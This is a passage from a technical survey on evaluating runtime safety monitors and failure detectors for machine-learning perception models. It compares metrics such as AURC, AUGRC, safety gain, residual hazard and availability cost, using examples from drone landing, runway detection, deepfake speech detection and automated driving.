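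Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box with and without the misclassified images and averaged the results over the 54 tests:

| Images used to fit the monitor | Recall of errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Correctly classified images only | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The gain in recall is small but consistent (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). Precision is significantly worse in the paired test (p = 0.0016), though rounding hides the drop. The tighter boxes catch a few more errors and reject a few more correct answers. The team tried this only with Outside-the-Box because that monitor needs no threshold. A monitor that averages over thousands of images might gain less, since a few outliers would hardly move the average.

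### Risk and coverage

Precision and recall describe the rejected inputs and the errors. An operator may care more about the answers that get through. Selective prediction, a field that studies models with the option not to answer, uses two quantities for this:

- coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs
- risk = accepted inputs on which the model is wrong / accepted inputs

In the first example, the perfect OOD detector and the confidence-based detector both have a coverage of 90%, but their risks are 5.0% and 2.8%.

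To draw a risk–coverage curve, the tester sorts the inputs from least to most suspicious, accepts them one at a time and calculates the risk at each step. Here is a curve with five inputs:

| Inputs accepted | Model's answer on the latest one | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | wrong | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

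At full coverage, the risk is the model's error rate. A good detector ranks the errors last, so the curve stays near zero until most inputs are accepted. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve, and lower is better. Averaging the five risks gives an AURC of about 30%. If both errors were ranked last, it would be 13%.

An engineer can use the curve to find how many inputs the system must reject to keep wrong answers to one in 100. If the system must accept 95% of inputs, the curve also shows the error rate to expect, provided that the test inputs resemble those in service.

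### The case for one test of all failure detectors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that researchers should judge every method for detecting a classifier's failures by the AURC. They point out that researchers in OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty all claim to be working on detecting failures, but rarely compare methods across these fields.

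Like Guérin and colleagues, they argue that a detector meant to catch the model's errors should be scored against those errors. They also object that each field covers only some causes of failure. Most OOD research tests only on new classes, while the other fields mostly test on familiar data. Few studies had looked at the cases in between, such as new breeds of a known animal or tissue slides from a new hospital.

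Their other objection is that some detection methods alter the classifier's training, which changes the errors the detector has to find. Suppose model A makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers and its detector catches 60. Model B makes 300, many of them obvious, and its detector catches 240. B's detector has higher recall (80% against 60%), but it misses 60 errors, while A's misses 40. An AUROC calculated on right and wrong answers has the same weakness. The AURC depends on both the model's accuracy and the detector's ranking.

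ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate whether the classifier is right. It ranked errors better than a baseline that averages the classifier's probabilities over several runs with random units switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 the baseline had the better (lower) AURC, 6.7% against 7.3%.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four fields on wildlife photographs, tissue slides and several standard datasets. None of the published methods beat simple softmax-based scores across the whole range of failures. The table gives the AURC of two detectors on a vision transformer. The familiar data come from CIFAR-100, and in the second row the classifier had learned broader groups of the CIFAR-100 classes.

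| Test images | Top probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New kinds of object within known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted, such as by blur or noise | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance, which had done well in OOD research, performed best only on two sets of new classes. The last three values in each column are high because every new-class image counts as an error, so these values depend heavily on how many new-class images the test includes.

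Top probability benefits from the change of scoring, which often rewards the alarms on ambiguous familiar images that Li and colleagues count against it.

Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for new classes, where they leave the model's errors on familiar images out of the test because counting them would obscure how well a detector finds new classes. However, these are exactly the errors that the simulated perfect detector missed in Guérin and colleagues' tests. Without them, a perfect OOD detector would separate every failure from every correct answer. A tester who wants to know how many errors get through should keep the errors on familiar images in the test.

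They also found that rounding can lower the baseline's score. A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so the detector can't rank them. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened in 82% of cases when using standard 32-bit numbers. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% at 64 bits. Anyone who compares a new detector with top probability should therefore calculate the softmax with 64-bit numbers, or the new detector may score higher only because of rounding.

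### How one confident error can dominate the AURC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, later showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to errors on the inputs the detector scores as most reliable.

In the five-input example, swapping the first two inputs puts an error first, which raises the risk at 20% coverage from 0% to 100% and the AURC from 30% to 50%. Swapping the last two inputs instead raises the AURC to only 35%. Both swaps move one error ahead of one correct answer, but the first increases the AURC by four times as much. In a test with 10,000 inputs, an error in first place adds more than twice as much to the AURC as an error in 100th place, although both are among the most trusted 1%.

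Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all inputs rather than by the accepted ones. They call this the generalised risk, and the area under its curve the AUGRC. In the example, the five values are 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, with an average of 20%. Either swap raises the average to 24%. When answers are simply right or wrong, the area depends only on the model's accuracy (acc) and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

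- AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ · (1 − acc)²

A model with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 90% has an AUGRC of 0.60%. One with 96% accuracy and an AUROC of 88% has a lower, and therefore better, AUGRC of 0.54%, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the poorer ranking.

The difference also appears in real data. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One had a more accurate classifier and ranked errors better, but it had the worse AURC because of a few very confident errors. The team found that many of the images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few labelling mistakes can determine which method has the better AURC. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

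A deployed system uses only one threshold, where every accepted error counts once in either measure. For a particular drone, the risk and coverage at the chosen threshold matter more than either area. The areas are more useful for comparing methods before anyone has set a threshold.

### Working without labels

All of these measures need labels, which are expensive to collect after deployment and sometimes impossible to get in time, for example when a hospital model predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks.

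A tester can save labour by labelling separate samples of the accepted and rejected inputs. Suppose a detector rejects 2,000 of 100,000 independent images, and people label 500 images from each group. They find 150 errors among the rejected images and 5 among the accepted ones. At those rates, the detector catches about 600 errors in the full set and misses 980, for a recall of 38%. However, five errors in 500 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the recall could be from 21% to 65%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the accepted images, so the tester should label mostly accepted images from then on.

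Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to notice a loss of accuracy without any labels from service. Their method, D3M, looks for disagreement between slightly different versions of the same model:

1. Developers train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible outputs for each input rather than a single one.
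2. They take a batch of held-out familiar inputs and draw many sets of predictions from that range. For each set, they calculate the share of the batch on which it disagrees with the model's normal answers, and they keep the largest share.
3. They repeat this with many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
4. In service, the monitor does the same with each new batch and raises an alarm if the disagreement is above, say, the 95th percentile of the normal values.

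Suppose that percentile is 8%. A batch of night images with 6% disagreement would pass, even though the images look unusual, but a batch of foggy images with 15% would trigger an alarm. If nothing has changed, about 5% of batches trigger a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, the method detects harmful changes and resists false alarms on harmless ones. They tested it on images and medical records, including hospital data on deaths within 14 days. They report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with other methods.

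D3M evaluates batches, so it could alert an operator that a fleet needs retraining, but it can't make a drone brake. It also treats disagreement between versions of the model as a sign of error, so it raises no alarm if every version confidently mistakes a crane for sky. This is a concern because the versions differ only in the last layer and share the same features. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled outputs mostly agree with the normal answer, and they add extra randomness to compensate. No method that uses only inputs can detect when the correct answers change but the inputs don't, such as when a road sign gets a new meaning.

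### A new model needs a new test

A second objection to error scoring is that its results apply only to the model tested. Repeating the test after retraining takes little effort if the tester already has labelled images. It is harder to choose a detector for a new model without suitable OOD images to test with.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked detectors by the AURC and AUGRC. They found that simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at finding errors on familiar data for both types of network they studied. On shifted data, which detectors did best depended on the shape of the network's feature space.

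They therefore trained a simple predictor that takes eight measurements of this shape and returns a shortlist of detectors. They trained it on VGG-13 networks, then used it to make shortlists for ResNet-18 networks without using any OOD data for them. The average performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. That figure assumes the user picks the best detector on the shortlist, which still requires testing. Both networks are convolutional, so this result doesn't show that the shortlists would work for a transformer.

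### Missed people and accepted deepfakes

Error scoring normally counts every mistake equally, whether the model misses a distant bird or a person. Traub and colleagues' generalised risk can use any loss in place of this count, but choosing that loss takes a hazard analysis to decide how serious each error is. It is simpler to count only the errors that clearly matter.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) does this for person detection. Its monitor predicts whether YOLOv8, a widely used model that draws boxes around objects, has missed anyone in an image. An image counts as unsafe if even one person has no matching box. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general vision model. It is trained on images labelled safe or unsafe so that the two sets of features are similar on safe images and differ on unsafe ones.

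The team set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on familiar images and kept it for the unfamiliar ones, which cover six styles, including cartoons, sketches, tattoos and bad weather. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Bad weather | Average of six unfamiliar styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
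| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |
| KNN | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |

On familiar photographs, the OOD detectors KNN and ViM hardly helped, because YOLOv8 misses people in them for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as people being small or blocked from view by others. The new monitor helped a lot on these photographs. On unfamiliar styles, it beat KNN by only 1.4 percentage points, and YOLOv8 still missed almost two thirds of the people in the accepted images. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results.

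The comparison also favours the new monitor because, unlike the OOD detectors, it learned from labelled failures. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced their angle-based comparison with an ordinary small network trained on the same labels and features, it reached 83.7%. A network with the same labels but only DINO's features reached 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining labels with both sets of features. The percentages also exclude everyone in the rejected images, so coverage should be reported alongside them.

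Speech offers a case where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, added a monitor to classifiers that label recordings as genuine or fake. The monitor measures how far a recording's features are from those of the genuine and fake training recordings. If they are close to exactly one group, the system trusts the classifier's answer. If they are close to both or neither, it sends the recording for review. Prokeš and colleagues count three outcomes, which add up to 100%:

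- correctly trusted, when the monitor accepts and the classifier is right
- alerted, when the monitor sends the recording for review
- wrongly trusted, when the monitor accepts and the classifier is wrong

In the example with 10,000 inputs, the perfect OOD detector would score 85.5%, 10% and 4.5%. The next table gives results for the AASIST classifier, trained on one of two standard collections, ASVspoof 2019 or ASVspoof 5. In-the-Wild is a more realistic set of recordings. The last column gives the risk, which is the share of trusted recordings that were wrongly trusted.

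| Trained on | Tested on | Correctly trusted | Alerted | Wrongly trusted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 82.1% | 17.9% | 0.00% | 0% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 3.74% | 4.9% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | 24.3% | 75.5% | 0.27% | 1.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.13% | about 40% |
| ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 22.0% | 78.0% | 0.01% | below 0.1% |
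| ASVspoof 5 | In-the-Wild | 9.3% | 90.7% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Prokeš and colleagues stress that the share of deepfakes the system accepts as genuine without an alert fell below 1% in every test. In the fourth row, it fell from 59.4% to 0.15%. But the monitor achieved this by sending almost every recording for review, and alerting on all of them would have reduced the share to zero. The classifier was wrong on roughly 40% of the few recordings the monitor didn't flag.

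The second row has the most wrongly trusted recordings, but nearly all of these errors are genuine recordings that the classifier called fake. Even without the monitor, the classifier accepted only 0.02% of the deepfakes in that test. Whether such errors matter depends on the use. A journalist checking a leaked recording might drop a true story, while a bank's customer might only have to call again.

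The three counts are easy to understand, but they treat an alert the same way whether the classifier was right or wrong, so they don't measure the monitor's recall or precision on the classifier's errors. Splitting the alerts into those two groups would provide both figures, and the test data already has the necessary labels.

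## Measuring safety gained and availability lost

A monitor can catch many errors without making a drone much safer, because some errors are harmless and a false alarm can force a landing that is more dangerous than flying on. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures that can account for both problems. Selective prediction can already weight accepted errors by severity, but they point out that it ignores any harm caused by rejecting a correct answer.

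### Safety return and mission return

The method first gives two scores to every possible state z of the system and its surroundings. The mission reward r^M(z) measures progress on the task, and engineers choose it when they design the system. The safety reward r^S(z) comes from the hazard analysis and is low in a dangerous state, such as a collision.

Suppose the perception model f processes the input x_t at time t, and the run ends at time T. The two returns add up the rewards from the next moment onwards:

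- mission return: R^M_f(x_t) = Σ r^M(z_k), for k from t + 1 to T
- safety return: R^S_f(x_t) = Σ r^S(z_k), for k from t + 1 to T

Here z_k is the state at time k if the system acts on the model's answer f(x_t). A monitor m can change what the system does next, so the monitored model (f, m) has its own pair of returns. So does a perfect model f\*, which always gives the right answer. The three measures are differences between these returns, averaged over the inputs in the operating domain according to how likely each one is:

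- safety gain: SG = average of R^S_(f,m) − R^S_f
- residual hazard: RH = average of R^S_f\* − R^S_(f,m)
- availability cost: AC = average of R^M_f − R^M_(f,m)

Suppose the average safety return is 0.90 for the model alone, 0.96 with the monitor and 0.99 for a perfect model. The safety gain is 0.06 and the residual hazard is 0.03. If the monitor also lowers the average mission return from 0.95 to 0.80, the availability cost is 0.15.

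When the safety gain and the residual hazard are added together, the monitored model's return cancels out:

- SG + RH = average of R^S_f\* − R^S_f

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored model, 0.09 in the example, and it doesn't depend on the monitor. The two measures therefore have the same sum for every monitor tested on the same model and inputs. Readers can quickly check a published comparison by confirming that this sum is the same in every row.

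If the monitor's interventions do more harm than they prevent, the residual hazard is larger than the original hazard and the safety gain is negative. The availability cost can also be negative, for example if an alarm makes the drone slow down and finish a delivery that would otherwise have ended in a crash.

The definitions assume that the system behaves as safely as possible when its perception is perfect. The residual hazard excludes hazards with other causes, such as a planner that flies too close to walls. In their earlier study of drone landing, Guerin and colleagues checked something close to this assumption by giving the landing software the correct labels for the training images instead of the model's output. They found no errors in the software's choice of landing zones.

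### Two approximations and what they assume

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a real drone. That would require a model of everything that could happen after each image, along with the correct answer for every input in the operating domain.

Guerin and colleagues therefore replace the true returns with estimates. The simplest estimates look at one image at a time:

- The safety return is 0 if the model is wrong and the monitor accepts, and 1 otherwise.
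- The mission return is 0 if the model is right and the monitor rejects, and 1 otherwise.

With n test images, the three measures then come straight from the confusion table:

- SG = TP / n
- RH = FN / n
- AC = FP / n

The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by the model's error rate, and its false alarm rate is the availability loss divided by the model's accuracy.

These estimates assume that every accepted error does the same harm, every correct rejection makes the system completely safe, and a false alarm reduces only availability. The safety gain therefore can't be negative. All three assumptions fail for a drone that is above a motorway and has landing as its only fallback. The full definitions also assume that the input represents the whole situation, but a forward camera may show the same picture over a field and over a road.

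The other approximation is to average over a labelled dataset instead of the operating domain. This assumes that the dataset contains the same mix of conditions the system will meet in service. If 10% of the test images show fog but only 1% of those seen in service do, errors in fog count ten times too much. Guerin and colleagues assume that their data is representative in their experiments, but say that this assumption would need strong justification in practice.

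### Two monitors for an image classifier

Guerin and colleagues first tried the measures on a small classifier with 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images. They added copies of these images with altered brightness and compared two monitors. Both used isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. One monitor used the classifier's internal features, and the other used features from an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses and rebuilds images. The team set both thresholds to reject 30% of the training images.

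Scored against the classifier's errors, the results were:

| Monitor's features | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to 0.324 in one case and 0.325 in the other, a difference due to rounding, so the classifier was wrong on about 32% of the images.

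When the team instead scored the monitors on finding the images with altered brightness, the autoencoder monitor again had a much higher safety gain.

Guerin and colleagues attribute the autoencoder monitor's higher availability cost to its lack of information about the classifier's predictions. However, it also rejects more than twice as many images, 48.8% against 22.8%. (Each figure is the safety gain plus the availability cost.) A fairer comparison is with a monitor that rejects the same share of images at random. If a random monitor rejects a share q and the model's error rate is h, then on average

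- SG = q · h
- AC = q · (1 − h)

Rejecting 48.8% of images at random would give a safety gain of 0.158, so the autoencoder monitor's 0.184 is a modest improvement. Rejecting 22.8% at random would give 0.074, the same gain as the classifier-based monitor. That monitor was no better than random selection at finding errors, although its safety gain looks useful by itself.

### Rejecting a good landing zone

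The drone-landing case shows how a false alarm can reduce safety. The software ranks several possible zones, and the monitor checks them in order. If it rejects them all, the drone comes down by parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues used the monitor that reruns the model at full resolution on each proposed zone. They tested it on the same 70 aerial images from the earlier study, plus five altered copies of each, for a total of 420. The alterations were changed brightness, fog, motion blur and two kinds of pixel fault. The researchers left out availability cost because, once the emergency has begun, the system is meant only to protect people.

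They scored the monitor in two ways. The simpler one checks whether it rejects each unsafe zone and ignores false alarms. The other compares the safety of the places where the drone would finally land with and without the monitor. A place scores 0 if it contains any forbidden ground, such as road or building. Otherwise its score is

- S = κ + (1 − κ) · (1 − average hazard of the ground)

The constant κ keeps a gap between the scores of forbidden and permitted ground. Guerin and colleagues set it to 0.5 in the earlier study. They gave low vegetation a hazard of 0, people 1, unidentified background 2 and trees 3, then divided these values by 3. People rate low because the drone comes down by parachute, while trees rate high because they hide what is underneath from the camera. With these values, a zone with 80% low vegetation and 20% trees scores 0.9.

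| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 |
| Safety of the final landing place | 0.108 | 0.212 |

The two rows aren't on the same scale. The first row adds up to 1, so its figures appear to be shares of the unsafe zones, which would make 0.805 a recall. In the second row, the total hazard is 0.320, and the monitor removed 0.108, or 34%. So the monitor appears to catch about 80% of unsafe zones but removes only about a third of the hazard.

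Guerin and colleagues explain the gap by the false alarms, since rejecting a good zone can leave the drone without another safe option. They note that the safety gain can even be negative. An invented example with three images shows how:

| Model alone lands on | Monitor's decision | Monitored drone lands on | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road (0) | Rightly rejects | Grass (1.0) | +1.0 |
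| Grass (1.0) | Wrongly rejects | Trees (0.5) | −0.5 |
| Grass with some trees (0.9) | Wrongly rejects, with no other zone left | Road, by parachute (0) | −0.9 |

The monitor catches the only unsafe choice, so its recall is 100%, but its safety gain is −0.13. In the earlier study, Guerin and colleagues found that their landing system was much safer than opening the parachute immediately. A monitor that rejects every zone would lose that advantage.

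### Three monitors for runway detection

Dario and colleagues used the same measures to test their three monitors, which check the operating domain, the training distribution and the model scope. They trained the model, a small version of the object detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and kept all the images of each runway in a single set.

The monitors work as follows:

- The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the specified limits. It can't check the weather because the dataset has no weather records.
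- The distribution monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all of the training images.
- The model-scope monitor works like Outside-the-Box, fitted only to the features of correct detections.

The main test had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the model missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match it. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images.

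The next table includes the three measures that Dario and colleagues report. The last three columns are calculated from those measures and do not appear in the paper. "Random gain" is the average safety gain from rejecting the same share of images at random.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images rejected | Random gain | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 20.2% |
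| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Distribution (OOD) | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| Domain and distribution | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 0.070 | 19.5% |
| Domain and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| Distribution and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 0.055 | 18.0% |
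| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 0.082 | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But most of this reduction comes from using the model less often. The monitors reject 41% of the images, and the error rate among the images they accept falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The model had got about three quarters of the rejected images right.

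On 2,212 images, the OOD monitor catches about five more errors than random rejection would on average. The number caught by random rejection would typically vary by about seven, so this test gives no evidence that the OOD monitor can find the model's errors on ordinary images. The model-scope monitor catches almost twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate, a difference too large to put down to chance in the choice of images. However, the images come from only 79 runways, so both comparisons are less certain than they would be if each image showed a different runway.

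Combining monitors leads to the same conclusion. Adding the OOD monitor to the domain monitor rejects another 14.4% of the images, and the model was wrong on 19% of these, about the same as its error rate on all the images the domain monitor accepted. Adding the model-scope monitor instead rejects another 7.2%, and the model was wrong on 39% of them. Both additions raise the safety gain to 0.074, but the OOD monitor rejects twice as many additional images.

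Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement one another because the gain from combining them nearly matches the sum of their separate gains. All three together gain 0.097, which is 76% of the sum, 0.127. The near match is weak evidence, because monitors that reject images independently at random would also overlap very little. Three such monitors with the same rejection rates would together gain 0.086, which is 85% of the sum of their own separate gains.

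The domain monitor's availability cost of 0.159 depends partly on whether correct answers outside the operating domain count as a loss. In the experiment, the position and angle limits define that domain, so every image this monitor rejects is outside it. If the aircraft shouldn't use the model there, the availability cost is zero. The table also shows that the model was only slightly more accurate inside the domain, with errors on 19.6% of images compared with 22% outside.

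The table can also help an engineer decide whether to use the model at all. With all seven combinations, at least 17.6% of the accepted images contain an error, so there are fewer than five correct accepted answers for each wrong one. If accepting an error is at least five times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, switching the model off scores better than using any of the combinations. One wrong image does not mean a crash, because an aircraft takes many images while landing, and the 70% overlap that the team required is strict. But Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors leave too little availability for a safety-critical system.

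### When the images are corrupted

Dario and colleagues repeated the test with five kinds of corruption at three strengths, producing 15 altered copies of the whole test set. They left the position and angle data unchanged, so the domain monitor couldn't detect the corruption. The table shows four of the OOD monitor's results, with the last two columns again calculated from the published figures.

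| Corruption | Model errors | Images rejected | SG | AC | Random gain | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.319 | 0.679 | 0.318 | 0% |
| Brightness, mild | 28.1% | 81.0% | 0.238 | 0.572 | 0.228 | 22.6% |
| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 40.0% | 0.089 | 0.311 | 0.097 | 25.5% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.075 | 40.6% |

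Under mild noise, the OOD monitor leaves no residual hazard because it rejects almost every image, including the 68% that the model got right. It is very good at recognising noise, but this result doesn't show whether it can tell which noisy images cause errors. In mild fog and medium frosted blur, it does worse than random rejection, so the accepted images contain a slightly higher share of errors than the full set.

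The model-scope monitor also performs poorly here. Under the strongest noise, the model is wrong on 81.6% of the images, but the monitor rejects only 13.2% of all images. Its safety gain is 0.047, less than half of what rejecting the same number of images at random would gain. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the features of each box the model draws, so it has nothing to check when the noise prevents the model from finding any runway.

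Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing obviously unusual images first and leaving the finer decisions to the model-scope monitor. They consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare. This is reasonable if the aircraft can land safely by other means. But the OOD monitor also rejects 19% of ordinary images, so it reduces availability even when there is no noise.

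### Changing the weights or the mix

Weighting errors by their consequences can reverse the ranking of two monitors. Guerin and colleagues note that, for a car that reads road signs, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit.

Suppose a drone's model is tested on 1,000 images and makes 90 minor errors and 10 dangerous ones that could cause a collision. Assume a dangerous error does 100 times as much harm as a minor one.

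| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors caught, out of 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Dangerous errors caught, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Safety gain with equal weights | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| Safety gain with consequence weights | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Residual hazard with consequence weights | 0.83 | 0.27 |

Monitor A gains more than twice as much as monitor B with equal weights, but B gains more than three times as much as A with consequence weights.

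The mix of inputs has a similar effect, as the runway results can show. Suppose an accepted error is three times as bad as a needless rejection, so that the net benefit of a monitor is SG − AC/3. On ordinary images, this is −0.009 for the OOD monitor and 0.018 for the model-scope monitor. Under the strongest noise, where the OOD monitor rejects everything, the values are 0.755 and 0.019. For a share π of very noisy images, the overall benefit is

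- (1 − π) · benefit on ordinary images + π · benefit on noisy images

If 1% of the images are very noisy, the OOD monitor's benefit is about −0.001 and the model-scope monitor's is 0.018. At 10%, the OOD monitor's benefit rises to 0.067, while the model-scope monitor's stays at 0.018. The OOD monitor has the larger benefit when more than about 3.5% of the images are very noisy. A test set with equal numbers of ordinary and noisy images would therefore favour the OOD monitor, even if the system almost never encounters such noise.

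An evaluator who doesn't know exactly how harmful each type of error is, or how often bad inputs occur, can compare monitors over a range of values. *Two Quantitative Methods Measuring Comparing Performance Binary Classifiers* (Petty, 2025) presents Drummond and Holte's cost curves for this comparison. The horizontal axis combines how common bad inputs are with how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Each monitor appears as a straight line from its false alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right, and the lower line is better.

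Suppose monitor C has a false alarm rate of 5% and misses 50% of errors, while monitor D has a false alarm rate of 20% and misses 10% of errors. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, D is better only when a missed error is more than about 37 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the model is wrong on 10% of inputs, D is better when a missed error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful.

The lines stay straight only if each monitor's two rates stay the same as errors become more common. The rates often change when the extra errors come from a shift. The runway OOD monitor rejects 19% of the model's correct answers on ordinary images, but almost 100% under mild noise. The evaluator should therefore measure each condition separately and then combine the results, as in the noise example.

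Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found that improving a model can make its safety monitor less effective. Suppose an old model is wrong on 10% of inputs and its monitor catches 60% of those errors, leaving a residual hazard of 0.04. A new model is wrong on only 6% of inputs, but its errors are harder to recognise and the monitor catches only 20% of them. The residual hazard rises to 0.048, so the system is slightly less safe even though the model is more accurate.

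### A fuzzy monitor for automated driving

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) used the three measures to compare monitors for a model that detects cars. The paper's own monitor learns readable rules about when the model is unreliable, based on conditions such as weather, time of day, road type and image contrast. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can partly match several typical situations. Training produced ten such situations, and the model was unreliable in two of them, one on city streets on a clear night with poor visibility and the other on city streets on an overcast day.

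Salvi and colleagues excluded those two situations from the operating domain, then compared the fuzzy monitor with three standard classifiers and a random monitor. They scored all five twice, first against every image in which the model missed an object, and then against only the hazardous misses, in which the model missed a car in the area directly ahead.

| Monitor | SG, all misses | RH, all misses | AC, all misses | SG, hazardous | RH, hazardous | AC, hazardous |
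|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others while keeping the system available. Their table supports only the claim about availability. The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain in both comparisons and caught none of the hazardous misses. It reduced availability only slightly, mostly because it rarely intervened. Salvi and colleagues may be right that there was little safety left to gain once they had excluded the unreliable conditions, but the monitor removed none of the hazard that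 remained.

For all misses, safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total in every row, but the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. The five rows therefore can't all describe the same model on the same images. The random monitor rejected 51% of the images with a miss but only 39% of the others, although a monitor that chooses at random should reject about the same share of each.

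Scoring only the hazardous misses is closer to what matters for safety, but it leaves very little data. The validation set had 2,626 images before the team removed those outside the operating domain, so a residual hazard of 0.005 is at most about 13 images. The team also calculated that the car would have to miss the vehicle ahead in 14 successive images before a crash, nine to lose track of it and five more to hit it. A test on single images can't show whether a monitor would interrupt such a run of misses in time.

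## Testing the whole system with and without the detector

Testing whether an alarm comes in time requires a closed-loop test, in which the system acts on the alarm and its actions change the inputs it receives next. If a drone brakes, the obstacle ahead grows more slowly in the camera image. If it drifts to the left, the camera shows parts of the street that never appear in a recording of a straight flight. A labelled dataset can't reproduce these changes, because its images stay the same whatever the detector outputs.

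### Running each scenario twice

The basic method is to run every scenario once with the detector and once without it. This is easiest in a simulator, which can return to the same starting state as often as the tester likes, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the scenarios before seeing any results, and fix the route, weather, traffic, sensor faults and starting position in each.
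2. Fix the random seeds, which determine the simulator's chance events, such as gusts of wind.
3. Run each scenario with the detector switched on but disconnected, so that it records its alarms and the system ignores them.
4. Run the scenario again with the detector connected to the fallback that the system will use in service.
5. Compare the two runs.

Even with the same seed, conditions can differ between the two runs if the simulator draws all its random numbers from one list. A monitored drone that stops early uses fewer numbers, which changes every later gust and pedestrian. Giving the wind, the traffic and each sensor a separate list keeps them the same in both runs. Some simulators also give slightly different results with the same seed, for instance because of timing on the graphics processor, so testers should repeat some of the disconnected runs to see how often the outcome changes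 by itself.

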